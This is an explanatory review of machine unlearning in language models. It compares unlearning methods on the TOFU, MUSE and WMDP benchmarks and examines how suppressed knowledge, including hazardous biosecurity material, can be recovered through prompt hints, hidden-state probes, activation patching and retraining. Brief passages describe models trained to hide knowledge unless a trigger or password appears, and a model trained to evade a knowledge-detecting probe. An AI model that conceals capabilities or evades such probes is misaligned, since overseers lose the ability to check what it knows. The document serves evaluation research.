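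The first term is a problem because it has no minimum. Reducing an answer's probability from one in ten thousand to one in a million lowers the loss as much as reducing it from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, although by one in ten thousand the model has in practice already stopped giving that answer. Training therefore keeps reducing the probability, and the damage spreads. Gradient ascent also penalises every token in the forget text alike. *SoK* gives the example of a sentence saying that a book's author was born in 1988. Only a few of its tokens identify the author or the date, but training makes "was born in" less likely too.

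Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is DPO without the preferred answer. Zhang and colleagues designed it to ease off once the model has stopped giving an answer:

*L*(NPO) = (2/β) × mean over *F* of log(1 + (*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p₀*(*y* | *x*))^β)

Here *p₀* is the probability under the original model, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The loss falls as *p* falls, but it can't go below zero. Each update points in the same direction as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

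*w* = 2*p*^β / (*p*^β + *p₀*^β)

At the start *p* equals *p₀*, so *w* is 1 and NPO behaves like gradient ascent. Once an answer has become a hundred times less likely, *w* drops to about 0.02 if β is 1, and the update almost stops. If β is 0.1, *w* is still 0.77, and as β approaches zero NPO turns into gradient ascent. For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only to the logarithm of that number under NPO. Developers usually add a retain term to NPO as well. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), SimNPO adjusts NPO for the length of each answer, so that long and short answers count more equally.

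### Scrambling a middle layer

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes hidden states instead of answers. It comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, who wanted to remove knowledge useful for building weapons. In an early version, called CUT, they compared the hidden states for "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a hazardous subject, and pushed the model in the direction of the novice. RMU uses a random direction instead:

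*L*(RMU) = mean over *F* of ‖*h*(*x*) − *c u*‖² + α × mean over *R* of ‖*h*(*x*) − *h₀*(*x*)‖²

For a text *x*, *h*(*x*) is the hidden state at one chosen layer of the model in training, and *h₀*(*x*) is the hidden state at the same layer of the original model. The vector *u* is a fixed random vector of length one, *c* sets how far the target lies from zero, α sets how much the retain set counts, and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two hidden states. The first term pushes the hidden states for all hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, while the second keeps those for other text close to their original values. Hidden states tend to be larger in deeper layers, so a fixed *c* works badly there. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes Adaptive RMU, which scales the target to the size of each text's original hidden state.

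Li and colleagues updated only the chosen layer and the two before it. The later layers keep their original weights, but on hazardous text they receive a hidden state of little use to them. RMU thus resembles a nerve block partway along the pathway, except that the three retrained layers may have held some of the knowledge.

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, suggest that the random target adds noise that obscures the knowledge. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to add a fixed random vector to its hidden states on hazardous text. Its accuracy on questions about that material fell from 54.4% to 25.6%, roughly chance. Adding a vector associated with truthfulness worked nearly as well, at 28.2%, and also made the model more truthful on a separate test. When they instead removed the part of the hidden state along a random direction, accuracy fell only to 50.2%.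 This fits the noise explanation, since removing a random direction should do little when it contains almost nothing about any particular subject. But the scores can't show whether the knowledge survived beneath the noise.

### Three benchmarks and their scores

Researchers mostly compare these methods on three benchmarks. One of them, TOFU, has 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors, 20 for each (*TULIP*, 2026). Models have no prior information about these authors, so researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10%. They can also fine-tune another copy of the original model on only the remaining authors, which produces a retain-only model with little compute.

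TOFU's standard measure of forgetting starts from the truth ratio. For each question *q*, it compares how probable the model finds some wrong answers with how probable it finds a paraphrase of the right one:

truth ratio = mean over wrong answers of *p*(wrong | *q*)^(1/length) ÷ *p*(right | *q*)^(1/length)

The exponent adjusts for the number of tokens in each answer. A low ratio means the model favours the true answer. The tester computes the ratio for every forget question, once with the unlearned model and once with the retain-only model, and uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the two sets of ratios could come from the same distribution. The p-value is the forget quality. Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. A second score, model utility, averages nine measurements on the retained authors, real authors and general facts. *GUARD* (2025) specifies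 a harmonic mean, so a single measurement near zero pulls the whole score down.

A high forget quality means only that the test did not detect a difference, and a difference is easier to miss with fewer questions. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) approximates the p-value as 2 exp(−*nD*²), where *n* is the number of forget questions and *D* is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If *D* is 0.2, forget quality is about 0.4 with the 40 questions of the 1% task, which is a comfortable pass, but about 0.0000002 with the 400 questions of the 10% task. Some of the extra difficulty of forgetting more authors is therefore statistical. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that forget quality also depends heavily on whether the tester uses the original right answer or a paraphrase.

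On the 1% task, Zhang and colleagues found that gradient ascent reached its best forget quality after six updates and then collapsed, with or without a retain term. On the 10% task, NPO with a retain term was the only method to pass while largely preserving utility. Its answers about forgotten authors were fluent sentences with the wrong details, much like those of a model never trained on those authors. TOFU's standard scores don't test whether the two models are also alike internally.

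*MUSE* (2024) uses real text, either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books, depending on the version. It sets out six criteria, three of which concern forgetting. Verbatim memorisation measures how closely the model reproduces the wording of the forget text. Knowledge memorisation measures whether the model can answer questions about the text's content. Privacy leakage measures whether an outsider could tell that the model was ever trained on the text.

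For privacy leakage, the tester compares the model's loss on the forget text with its loss on similar text that it never saw. If the loss on the forget text is unusually low, the text was probably in the training data, and if it is unusually high, someone probably tried to remove the text, which also reveals that it was there. The best score is therefore close to zero, as it is for the retain-only model. *GROM* (2026) reports values above 100 for both NPO and GradDiff on the news version, a sign of too much unlearning. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that the underlying test can vary a lot from one random sample to another, so these figures are somewhat noisy.

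WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests knowledge that a model learned in its original training. It now has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Li and colleagues avoided the most dangerous facts and asked about related ones, so that publishing the questions wouldn't help an attacker. Researchers use biology papers and passages from GitHub as the forget set, not the questions themselves. They then measure accuracy on the questions, where guessing among the four options gives 25%.

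In the original experiments, CUT reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3% on biosecurity and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity. The model's average score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but it lost much more in the sections on virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the hazardous material.

WMDP has no retain-only model, because making one would mean repeating the original training. Researchers aim for a score of 25% instead, but a retain-only model would probably score higher because it would still know general biology. A score of 25% might mean that the method has removed too much knowledge, or that it has only disrupted the model's ability to answer.

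### Why a low loss does not imply erasure

The losses for GradDiff and NPO depend only on the probabilities the network gives to answers, so two networks that give the same probabilities have the same loss, even if they work differently inside. Training could make the network less likely to name Draco Malfoy's house by erasing the association between Malfoy and the house wherever the network stores it. It could also lower the right answer's score at the last step, stop a late layer from passing the answer on, or turn Malfoy's name into a trigger for guessing. All of these reduce the loss, and nothing in the formula favours erasure. Training follows whichever route lowers the loss fastest from the current weights. RMU leaves similar freedom, because its loss sets a target for the hidden states at one layer but doesn't specify how the network should reach it.

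*An Illusion of Unlearning?* demonstrates the shallowest kind of unlearning in classification networks. Retraining only the final classifier brought accuracy on the forgotten class close to zero, but the hidden states still distinguished that class well. Where a method changes the network is also a poor guide to where the knowledge was. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examined methods that update only the weights supposedly responsible for the target knowledge. According to *SoK*, they found that updating randomly chosen regions worked equally well.

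There is some evidence that gradient ascent makes the forgotten topic a trigger for a general failure to answer. *SoK* describes an experiment in which testers paired a question from the forget set with one from the retain set. Unlearned models failed on the retained question as well, although they could answer it alone. If training had only deleted the forgotten facts, the retained question should have been unaffected. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports that unlearning leaves detectable traces in behaviour and hidden states, which a model trained only on the retain set would not have.

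Many developers save memory by training a small add-on called a LoRA adapter while the original weights stay fixed. *SoK* notes that this method can't erase anything from those weights, whatever loss function is used. Anyone who can detach the adapter can recover the original model, much as a nerve conducts again when the anaesthetic clears.

### What the updates change

An early attempt to find out what fine-tuning had changed came from Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a second part, the MLP, which processes each token separately. Researchers often treat the MLP as a memory. It compares the hidden state with many learned patterns and computes a coefficient *m* for each one. Every pattern also has a value vector *v*, a fixed list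 of weights, and the MLP adds these up in proportion to the coefficients:

MLP output = *m₁v₁* + *m₂v₂* + … + *mₙvₙ*

On this account, the value vectors hold the facts, and the coefficients determine which ones the model uses for a given prompt. Unlearning could change the vectors, the coefficients, or the attention part of the network.

Hong and colleagues used DPO and GradDiff to unlearn ten well-known concepts, such as Harry Potter, from each of two 7-billion-parameter models. They then restored one original component at a time, in five layers at once, and measured how much this closed the gap between the unlearned and original models' output scores, with 1 meaning full recovery. Restoring the value vectors gave scores below 0.001. Restoring the attention outputs in later layers gave scores above 0.3 in one setting and 0.4 in another. Restoring the coefficients in just the last two or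 three layers gave 0.8 or more, and restoring coefficients and attention together gave more than 0.9.

The high score for the coefficients is less conclusive than it looks, because Hong and colleagues copied them from the original model while it was processing the same question, so they carried the results of all its earlier layers. Copying them might have restored the answer even if unlearning had destroyed everything in those layers. The experiment does show that the value vectors in the last layers still worked, because the answer returned without any repair to them. The concepts came from a benchmark first released earlier in 2024 and described in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025). To build it, the researchers looked for value vectors that encode particular concepts and collected hundreds of them. Existing unlearning methods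 barely altered these vectors. Disabling them directly removed the associated knowledge, which is good evidence that they had been storing at least part of it.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compared 12 unlearning methods by how much each changed the network's sensitivity to its own weights. Before and after unlearning, they measured how strongly a small change in each weight they studied would affect the model's predictions on three sets of texts: the forget texts, related texts that the model should keep, and Wikipedia articles. A well-aimed method would change this sensitivity a lot on the forget texts and only a little on the others.

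Few methods came close to this on WMDP. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, RMU cut accuracy on the hazardous questions by 48% of its original value and GradDiff by 55%, but their internal changes were very different. GradDiff produced a shift of 2.8% on the forget texts and 11.4% on Wikipedia, and it ruined the model's general abilities. RMU produced a shift of only 0.2% on Wikipedia, but 6.0% on the related texts and 7.1% on the forget texts. The error margins of those last two figures overlap, so RMU may have affected both kinds of text equally. DPO produced a shift of 7.6% on the forget texts and 17.8% on the related ones, although accuracy on related questions fell by only 6.6%.

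The results also depended on the model. RMU had almost no internal effect on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and in another model it affected the related texts at least as much as the forget texts. Ataee and Triantafillou stress that their measure shows where a network has changed, not whether the knowledge is gone. On TOFU, most methods left almost no trace by this measure. The methods may have failed, or facts learned in a brief round of fine-tuning may be easy to remove.

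### Losing the keywords

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, approached the problem through the prompt. They deleted one token at a time and measured how much less likely the model's answer became:

contribution of a token = log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*(*y* | *x* without that token)

They averaged this over the tokens of the answer *y* and treated the tokens with the largest positive contributions as keywords. They describe the keywords as the model's focus, but their measure uses only the model's output probabilities, and they did not look at the attention parts of the network.

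Before unlearning, one model correctly answered that nurses and other staff in NHS Scotland had accepted a pay rise of 6.5%, and its answer depended on words such as "rise" and "Scotland". After unlearning, the model answered 7%, and the answer no longer depended on those words. To see how general this was, the researchers tested six methods on three models, using BBC news, the Harry Potter books and the biosecurity part of WMDP. Four of the methods combined gradient ascent or NPO with one of two retain terms, and the fifth was RMU. The sixth, the task vector method, trains a copy of the model further on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights.

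For news questions that the unlearned models still got right, the keywords matched the original ones in about 70% of cases, compared with 35% for questions they now got wrong. The drop was smaller for the books (50% to 28%) and smallest for WMDP (24% to 18%). Zhang and colleagues conclude that unlearning works largely by disrupting the link between keywords and the right answer. The comparison alone can't establish this, because a wrong answer will naturally depend on different words from a right one, so the lost keywords could be a by-product of forgetting. On WMDP, the difference is also too small to explain much.

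Their next experiment is stronger evidence. They left the weights unchanged and added a short instruction to the prompt to focus on the original keywords. On average, the model recovered between about a third and a half of the lost answers, depending on the benchmark. A hint that contains only words from the question can't supply the answer, so the model probably still had many of these answers. Some of the recoveries may have been luck, especially on WMDP, because the researchers tried different combinations of keywords and each question has only four options. Giving the same hints to a retain-only model would show how many recoveries to expect from luck.

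Training for longer made some of the lost answers harder to recover, but it also damaged the model. In the worst cases, the model produced nonsense that didn't depend on any of the words in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the penalty on every token in the forget text, including common words that the model needs for everything else. RMU was less prone to this collapse, but training with it for longer also did little to stop the answers from coming back.

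## Reading forgotten material from a model's hidden states

Zhang and colleagues recovered lost answers by putting keyword hints in the prompt. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also look for the forgotten material in the model's hidden states. Several research groups have found a good deal of it there, though some of what they found may have come from the tools they used.

### How an output layer can hide information

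Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, proved a theorem about how much a hidden state can hold without the output revealing it. The theorem covers a single step of text generation, in which the output layer turns the final hidden state *h* into a score for each token. Suppose *h* carries a secret *S*, such as a fact about a forgotten author, as a shift along some direction *v*:

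*h* = average hidden state + (signal + noise) × *v* + parts at right angles to *v*

The signal is the average shift for a given secret, and the noise is the variation around it. Whether the secret affects the next token depends on how the output layer responds to *v*. Softmax uses only the differences between scores, so if a shift along *v* raises every token's score equally, the probabilities stay the same. In practice some scores will rise slightly more than others. The theorem uses a number ε for the largest deviation from an equal rise when the hidden state moves one unit along *v*. It then gives two bounds:

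information about *S* in the hidden state ≥ ½ log(1 + *N* / *t*²)

information about *S* in the next token ≤ ε² × variance of the signal

Here *t*² is the variance of the noise, and *N* is the signal's entropy power, meaning the variance of an equally unpredictable Gaussian (bell-shaped) signal. The first bound is close to the standard formula for a noisy telephone line, where a listener can learn more when the noise is weaker relative to the signal. To get the second, Reisizadeh and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities under two different secrets. Apart from an equal shift in every token's score, which doesn't change the probabilities, the scores differ by at most ε times the distance between the two signals. The information revealed grows only with the square of that difference.

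For a Gaussian signal with variance 1, noise with variance 0.1, and ε = 0.01, *N* is 1, so the hidden state holds at least ½ log(1 + 1/0.1) = ½ log 11, or about 1.2 nats. A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms, and 1.2 nats is roughly enough to pick out one of three equally likely answers. The next token carries at most 0.01² × 1 = 0.0001 nats. By the same argument, someone who asked the question 10,000 times would learn at most about one nat. Someone who could see the exact scores might learn much more, because small differences are easy to magnify.

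The first bound doesn't contain ε, so a developer could eliminate the leak at the output by changing only the output layer, and the hidden state would still hold as much information as before. This is the same situation as the edit that stopped a model from naming Draco Malfoy's house.

The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the noise is Gaussian and that both the noise and the parts of *h* at right angles to *v* are independent of the prompt and the secret. Taken literally, this can't be true of an ordinary language model, because the prompt completely determines the hidden state, so there is no independent noise. The first bound also requires a signal that varies continuously. If the secret has a fixed list of possible values, such as four school houses, *N* and the bound are both zero, even when the answer is easy to read.

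The two bounds also assume different knowledge of the prompt. The first limits what the hidden state reveals to someone who doesn't know the prompt, and the second limits what the next token reveals to someone who does. A hidden state that encodes only the user's question would therefore count as holding information about the answer, since each question has one right answer. A retain-only model's hidden states also encode the question. So the theorem shows that an output layer can hide what a hidden state contains, but it gives no reason to think that any particular unlearning method produces such a model.

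Such gaps also arise without unlearning. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracked language models through their original training. Early in training, a probe could predict from the hidden states of a 6.9-billion-parameter model whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model's output did not yet reflect this. The probe and the output layer used different directions in the hidden state. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), earlier probing work has established that hidden states generally contain more information than next-token predictions do. So finding more information in an unlearned model's hidden states than in its output is not enough to show that unlearning failed.

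### Probing layer by layer

The simplest probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the hidden state by a weight and add up the results. Li and colleagues used linear probes to check RMU, the method that scrambles a middle layer, and found that the probes did badly on multiple-choice questions at every layer. Reisizadeh and colleagues think this test is too easy to pass, because a method only has to disrupt the ranking of a few options at one position in the text. The hidden states might still contain enough information to write out the answer.

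They therefore built a text-generating probe for each layer. Each probe was a copy of the unlearned model's output layer, trained to produce the forget set's answers directly from one layer's hidden states while the rest of the model stayed fixed. They trained each probe on 80% of the forget questions and tested it on the other 20%. The benchmarks were TOFU, the news version of MUSE, and the biosecurity part of WMDP, whose multiple-choice questions they rewrote as open-ended ones.

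On TOFU, almost every method leaked more from the hidden states than from the output. The researchers counted an answer as leaked if a separate language model judged that it implied the true answer.

When asked to continue the forgotten news articles, models unlearned with NPO or two related methods scored between 0 and 0.3 for matching the original wording, compared with 56.3 before unlearning. The probes still recovered a substantial amount of the wording from several layers. On questions about the articles' content, the probes beat the models' own answers only in the last few layers. For example, when asked what year Paul O'Grady had hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, according to John, the model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but a probe three layers before the end gave the right answer, 2005.

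Low scores in the earlier layers don't show that the material was absent there. Each probe started as a copy of the output layer, which normally takes the final hidden state as input, so it was best suited to hidden states from the last layers. An early layer may also contain information used to compute the answer in a later layer, but in a form that a single table of weights can't turn into words.

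The most surprising result was for RMU on WMDP, where it had the lowest score on the ordinary multiple-choice test (31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO), yet the text-generating probes recovered more hazardous material from it than from those two models. The probes also recovered substantial material from the gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO models, even though all three methods had brought leakage at the output close to zero.

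### Did the probe learn the answers itself?

A text-generating probe has enough weights to learn a lot from its own training data. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model used for the news articles, a copy of the output layer has about 131 million weights. Testing on new questions is only a partial safeguard, because they may overlap with the training questions. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, and a random 80/20 split would put about 16 of them in the training data. A probe that has learned an author's country and genre from those can make good guesses about the remaining four. The news benchmark had only 100 questions about the articles, so the same split leaves about 20 for testing.

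The best control is to train the same probe on a retain-only model, with the same questions and split. Anything the probe recovers there must come from its own training, general knowledge, or clues in the question, so only the excess recovered from the unlearned model is evidence of incomplete unlearning. Reisizadeh and colleagues compared the unlearned models with the original but reported no probe results for a retain-only model, so the size of this excess is unknown. It could be considerably smaller than the raw scores suggest, since even a model retrained without the news articles could answer some questions about them.

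Another option is a control task, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. The tester trains a second probe of the same design on altered labels, then subtracts its score from the real probe's. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows why it matters how the labels are altered. Its probe had to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning would lead to success. Later states succeeded at a different rate, so the probe could have done well just by recognising each state's position in the chain. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but made it random which question succeeded. On TOFU, a tester could similarly shuffle answers among questions of the same kind, pairing one author's name with another's birthplace. A probe that still did well on the shuffled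 answers would only have learned what typical answers look like.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, reduced the problem by using a probe with much less capacity to learn. The probe reads the model's hidden state at the end of each option in a multiple-choice question. Dingeto took questions the model answers correctly and averaged the difference between the hidden state for the right option and those for the wrong ones, which gives a single direction. On a new question, the option furthest along this direction counts as the one the model recognises. The direction comes entirely from other questions, so the probe can't have learned the new answer from its training data. Fitting the direction on ten questions worked about as well as fitting it on 160.

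RMU looked much more effective under this probe. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the probe picked the right option on 85% of WMDP questions before unlearning and 39% afterwards, compared with 35% on questions the model had never known. The probe also worked well on models that still had the knowledge but didn't show it in their answers. It found the right answer 85% of the time in a model that Dingeto had trained to answer wrongly unless the prompt contained a trigger, and 93% of the time in one that needed a password.

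Unlearning was less complete in Zephyr, the 7-billion-parameter model that Reisizadeh and colleagues used for WMDP. Dingeto's score for Zephyr fell from 91% to 46% after RMU and to 51% after NPO. Even so, the two studies' RMU results are hard to reconcile. RMU may have moved the knowledge away from the direction Dingeto measured but left it where a larger probe, trained on the scrambled hidden states, could still find it. Or the larger probe may have learned during training part of what it appeared to read from the hidden states. A retain-only model would help decide between these explanations, but none exists for WMDP. The nearest substitute is Dingeto's comparison with questions the model never knew, which nobody seems to have tried with text-generating probes.

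A low score from this probe is also weak evidence of erasure because a model can be trained to evade the probe. Dingeto trained one that kept its abilities while its score fell to that of a model without the knowledge. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) reports that training against J-Access, another internal measure of retained knowledge, improved the score without deleting the knowledge.

### Comparing the model before and after

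Probing an unlearned model doesn't show how much of the original information has gone. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compared the hidden states of the original and unlearned models on the same texts. They measured what these reveal about a yes-or-no label, namely whether a text belongs to the forget set. They then split the original model's information into two parts:

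information in the original model = unlearned information + residual information

Residual information is the information about the label that both models' hidden states share, while unlearned information is found only in the original model's hidden states. To estimate the residual information, the researchers trained a simple probe on each model's final hidden states and penalised disagreement between the two probes. If the probes can agree and still be accurate, the models share information about the label. The estimate is a lower bound because better probes might find more.

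For a question about a popular book by the fictitious author Hsiao Yun-Hwa, the probe on the original model gave a 95% probability that the question belonged to the forget set, and the probe on the unlearned model gave 17%, so most of the information was gone. For a question about the writing style of another fictitious author, Xin Lee Williams, the probabilities were 92% and 85%, so most of the information remained.

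On TOFU, gradient ascent left the most residual information in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (0.41 bits), and RMU left the least (0.08 bits). The order was the same in a Gemma model and a Qwen model. Goel and colleagues also tested a retrained model as a control, which the text-generating probes lacked. Its residual information was only 0.002 bits in Llama, so the hidden-state probes would probably not have found the same amount in any model.

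But the label covers only membership in the forget set, so a high score doesn't mean that anyone could recover the answers. A model's hidden states may distinguish questions about a forgotten author without containing any facts about that author. RMU, for example, moves the hidden states for all forget texts towards a single point, which should make them easy to pick out even if the facts are gone. Its low residual score is therefore puzzling.

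The figures are also slightly inconsistent. The two parts should sum to the information in the original model, which doesn't depend on the unlearning method, but for Llama they sum to 0.63 bits with gradient ascent and 0.89 bits with RMU. That gap of 0.26 bits is nearly as large as the difference in residual information between the best and worst methods, so small differences between methods probably mean little. The measure still seems relevant in practice, since residual information correlated with the success of attacks that retrain the model, at between 0.60 and 0.71 depending on the model family.

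### Moving hidden states between models

In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) used the original model instead of a trained probe to read the unlearned model's hidden states. In activation patching, a researcher replaces some of a model's hidden states at one layer with hidden states from another run, then lets the remaining layers continue. Lee and colleagues gave both models the same question with the right answer filled in. They took the unlearned model's hidden states at the positions where a model predicts the key words of the answer and inserted them into the original model at the same layer. If the original model still gives those words a high probability, the inserted hidden states contain what it needs to predict them.

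The obvious objection is that the original model already knows the answer. It might need only a hidden state that identifies the author, from which its later layers could retrieve the fact. It can also draw on earlier words in the question, whose hidden states nobody has replaced. To control for this, Lee and colleagues first repeated the procedure with hidden states from a retain-only model. For each layer, they calculated how much each swap reduced the log-probability of the key words:

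*D*(retain-only) = log *p* in the original model − log *p* after inserting the retain-only model's hidden states

*D*(unlearned) = log *p* in the original model − log *p* after inserting the unlearned model's hidden states

If *D*(retain-only) is close to zero, the original model can supply the answer by itself from that layer onwards, so the swap reveals nothing about the unlearned model. Lee and colleagues ignored layers where it was 0.05 or less. For the others, they calculated:

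erasure at a layer = *D*(unlearned) / *D*(retain-only), limited to the range from 0 to 1

The Unlearning Depth Score is the average of these ratios, with more weight on layers where *D*(retain-only) is large. A score of 0 means the unlearned model's hidden states are as useful for recovering the forgotten material as the original model's. A score of 1 means they are no more useful than those of a model that never saw the material.

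One model had been trained with DPO to say that it didn't know the answers. For a question whose answer was "historical fiction", the retain-only model's hidden states at layer 13 lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.30, but the unlearned model's lowered it by only 0.30. The erasure score was therefore 0.23 at that layer, and it was 0.21 over all layers. A more common technique, the logit lens, feeds a middle layer's hidden state straight into the original model's output layer. It gave a score of 0.80 for the same question, which would suggest that the fact was mostly gone. Lee and colleagues think that unlearning had distorted the hidden states in a way that the original model's later layers could correct but its output layer alone could not. The fact that an output layer can't decode something from a hidden state is therefore poor evidence that it is gone, even when the output layer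 comes from an intact model.

Lee and colleagues tested the score on 60 models, half of them trained with the forget set and half without. The score separated the two groups better than any of the 19 other measures tested, and the best threshold was 0.77. When they fine-tuned a model on only half of the forget set, it scored about 0.5, as it should.

Lee and colleagues then applied the method to 150 unlearned models. Training a model to answer forget questions with "I don't know" mostly left the facts in place. In one such model, the average score was only 0.08. Yes-or-no questions scored 0.62, but names, book titles and biographical details all scored below 0.05. Lee and colleagues suggest that learning to say "I don't know" changes more of the network for yes-or-no questions because it partly contradicts a plain "yes", whereas it doesn't contradict a person's name.

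Four methods appear in both this study and the audit by Goel and colleagues:

| Model | Residual information in bits (Goel and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter Llama) | Unlearning Depth Score (Lee and colleagues, 1-billion-parameter Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| SimNPO | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| RMU | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Retain-only | 0.002 | 1, by definition |

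On both measures, SimNPO does better than NPO, and NPO does better than gradient difference. RMU is best on one measure and second on the other. All four methods do worse than the retain-only model on both measures, and none reaches the dividing line of 0.77.

The retain-only control accounts for knowledge that the original model supplies, but the score can still overstate or understate erasure. A method that damages a model can appear to have erased a fact, because very noisy hidden states would ruin the original model's prediction whether or not they still contained the fact. The ratio can't exceed 1, so excessive damage gets the same score as perfect erasure. Lee and colleagues recommend checking the model's general abilities alongside the score.

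The score would instead be too low if part of *D*(retain-only) came from a mismatch between two separately trained models. A tester could check for this by swapping hidden states on questions that both models can answer, where the drop should be close to zero. The mismatch is probably small on TOFU, because the two models differ only in a short round of fine-tuning. It could be much larger between models that were pretrained separately.

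### Does the model use what a probe can read?

Even if a probe passes all of these controls, the model may not use the information when it answers, just as a preserved map of the hand need not cause pain. The information may also get further towards the output than the model's answers suggest.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, give an example of the second possibility in a model that had not been through unlearning. They asked a small model with 0.6 billion parameters whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It answered "yes" all 1,200 times, although half of the conclusions did not follow. A linear probe on its hidden states separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But most of this information had also reached the output. The model's score for "yes" minus its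 score for "no" was usually larger for valid conclusions, and this difference separated the two groups with a score of 0.89. The difference never fell below zero, where the model would have answered "no". Moving this threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

A tester who finds a forgotten answer in the hidden states should compare the probe's result with the model's own output probabilities before concluding that the output layer blocks the information. If the model gives the right answer a higher probability than a model trained only on the retained data would, the knowledge still affects the output, and rewording the question or sampling repeatedly might bring out the answer.

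Probes can also pick up features unrelated to knowledge. When Villuri and colleagues asked models to write the conclusions themselves, ten visible features of the text, such as length and format, predicted whether a conclusion was correct at least as well as probes on the hidden states did. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. Comparing the probe with a baseline that uses only the text controls for this.

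To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes. Dingeto tested the direction that marks the option a model recognises. Adding it to the hidden states of a wrong option made the Gemma model choose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions of the same size. Adding the direction that the output layer uses for the option's letter had no effect, so the recognition direction must have acted through the layers in between. Dingeto's experiment to show that the model needs this direction was inconclusive.

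That experiment used a model that had not unlearned the answers. The equivalent experiment in an unlearned model would be to strengthen the trace that a probe has found and see whether the right answer returns, with an equally strong random change for comparison. The Unlearning Depth Score can't replace this experiment, because it measures what the original model can do with the hidden states, and the unlearned model's later layers may have lost the ability to do the same. Even if they have, the knowledge would not count as erased, because anyone with a copy of the original model could use it to read the answer from the hidden states.

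## Bringing forgotten material back: retained knowledge or new learning

A probe may find information that the unlearned model can't use, and a large probe may have learned some of the answers itself. When a little further training makes the model give the forgotten answers, neither problem arises, because those answers come from the model's own layers. Further training can also reveal knowledge that probes miss. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that a linear probe reads hidden states and may not detect information stored in the weights. Such probes do badly on models unlearned with RMU, yet Deeb and Roger restored most of those models' accuracy by retraining them.

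Retraining a model in a relearning test can teach it new material as well as bring back what it retained. If a tester retrains on the forget set itself, even a model that had never seen the material would learn it. Counting the training steps doesn't solve this, because nobody knows how many steps would be too few for new learning. Testers can also easily miss answers that leak into the retraining data. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, criticise an earlier test in which researchers retrained a model on three Harry Potter books and then asked it to name Harry's friends, whose names appear on many pages of those books.

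### Two controls for new learning

The first control is to keep the test facts out of the retraining. After the developer unlearns the whole forget set, the tester retrains the model on some of the forgotten facts and asks about the others. The facts have to be independent, so that none can be worked out from the rest. If unlearning gave the model a general tendency to withhold answers, undoing it for some facts should undo it for the others. If unlearning deleted the facts, retraining on some of them can't restore the others.

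The second control is to give a retain-only model the same training. It will also improve a little, because it gets practice with the question format and because few sets of facts are perfectly independent. Subtracting its improvement gives the excess recovery:

gain = score on the held-out facts after training − score before

excess recovery = gain of the unlearned model − gain of the retain-only model

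In a hypothetical example, a developer uses two methods to unlearn 500 facts about fictitious towns, producing one model with each method. A tester retrains each model on 400 of the facts and asks open-ended questions about the other 100, some of which are easy to guess.

| Model (invented numbers) | Before | After | Gain | Excess recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only | 20% | 26% | 6 points | – |
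| Unlearned, method A | 22% | 64% | 42 points | 36 points |
| Unlearned, method B | 2% | 26% | 24 points | 18 points |

Method A suppressed the facts, since its model ends up 38 points above the retain-only model, which never saw them. Method B also shows excess recovery, but its model ends up with the same score as the retain-only model. Unlearning had damaged Method B's model so badly that it wrote nonsense and started at 2%, and the training repaired its ability to answer. Excess recovery is therefore good evidence of retained knowledge only if the final score is also above the retain-only model's.

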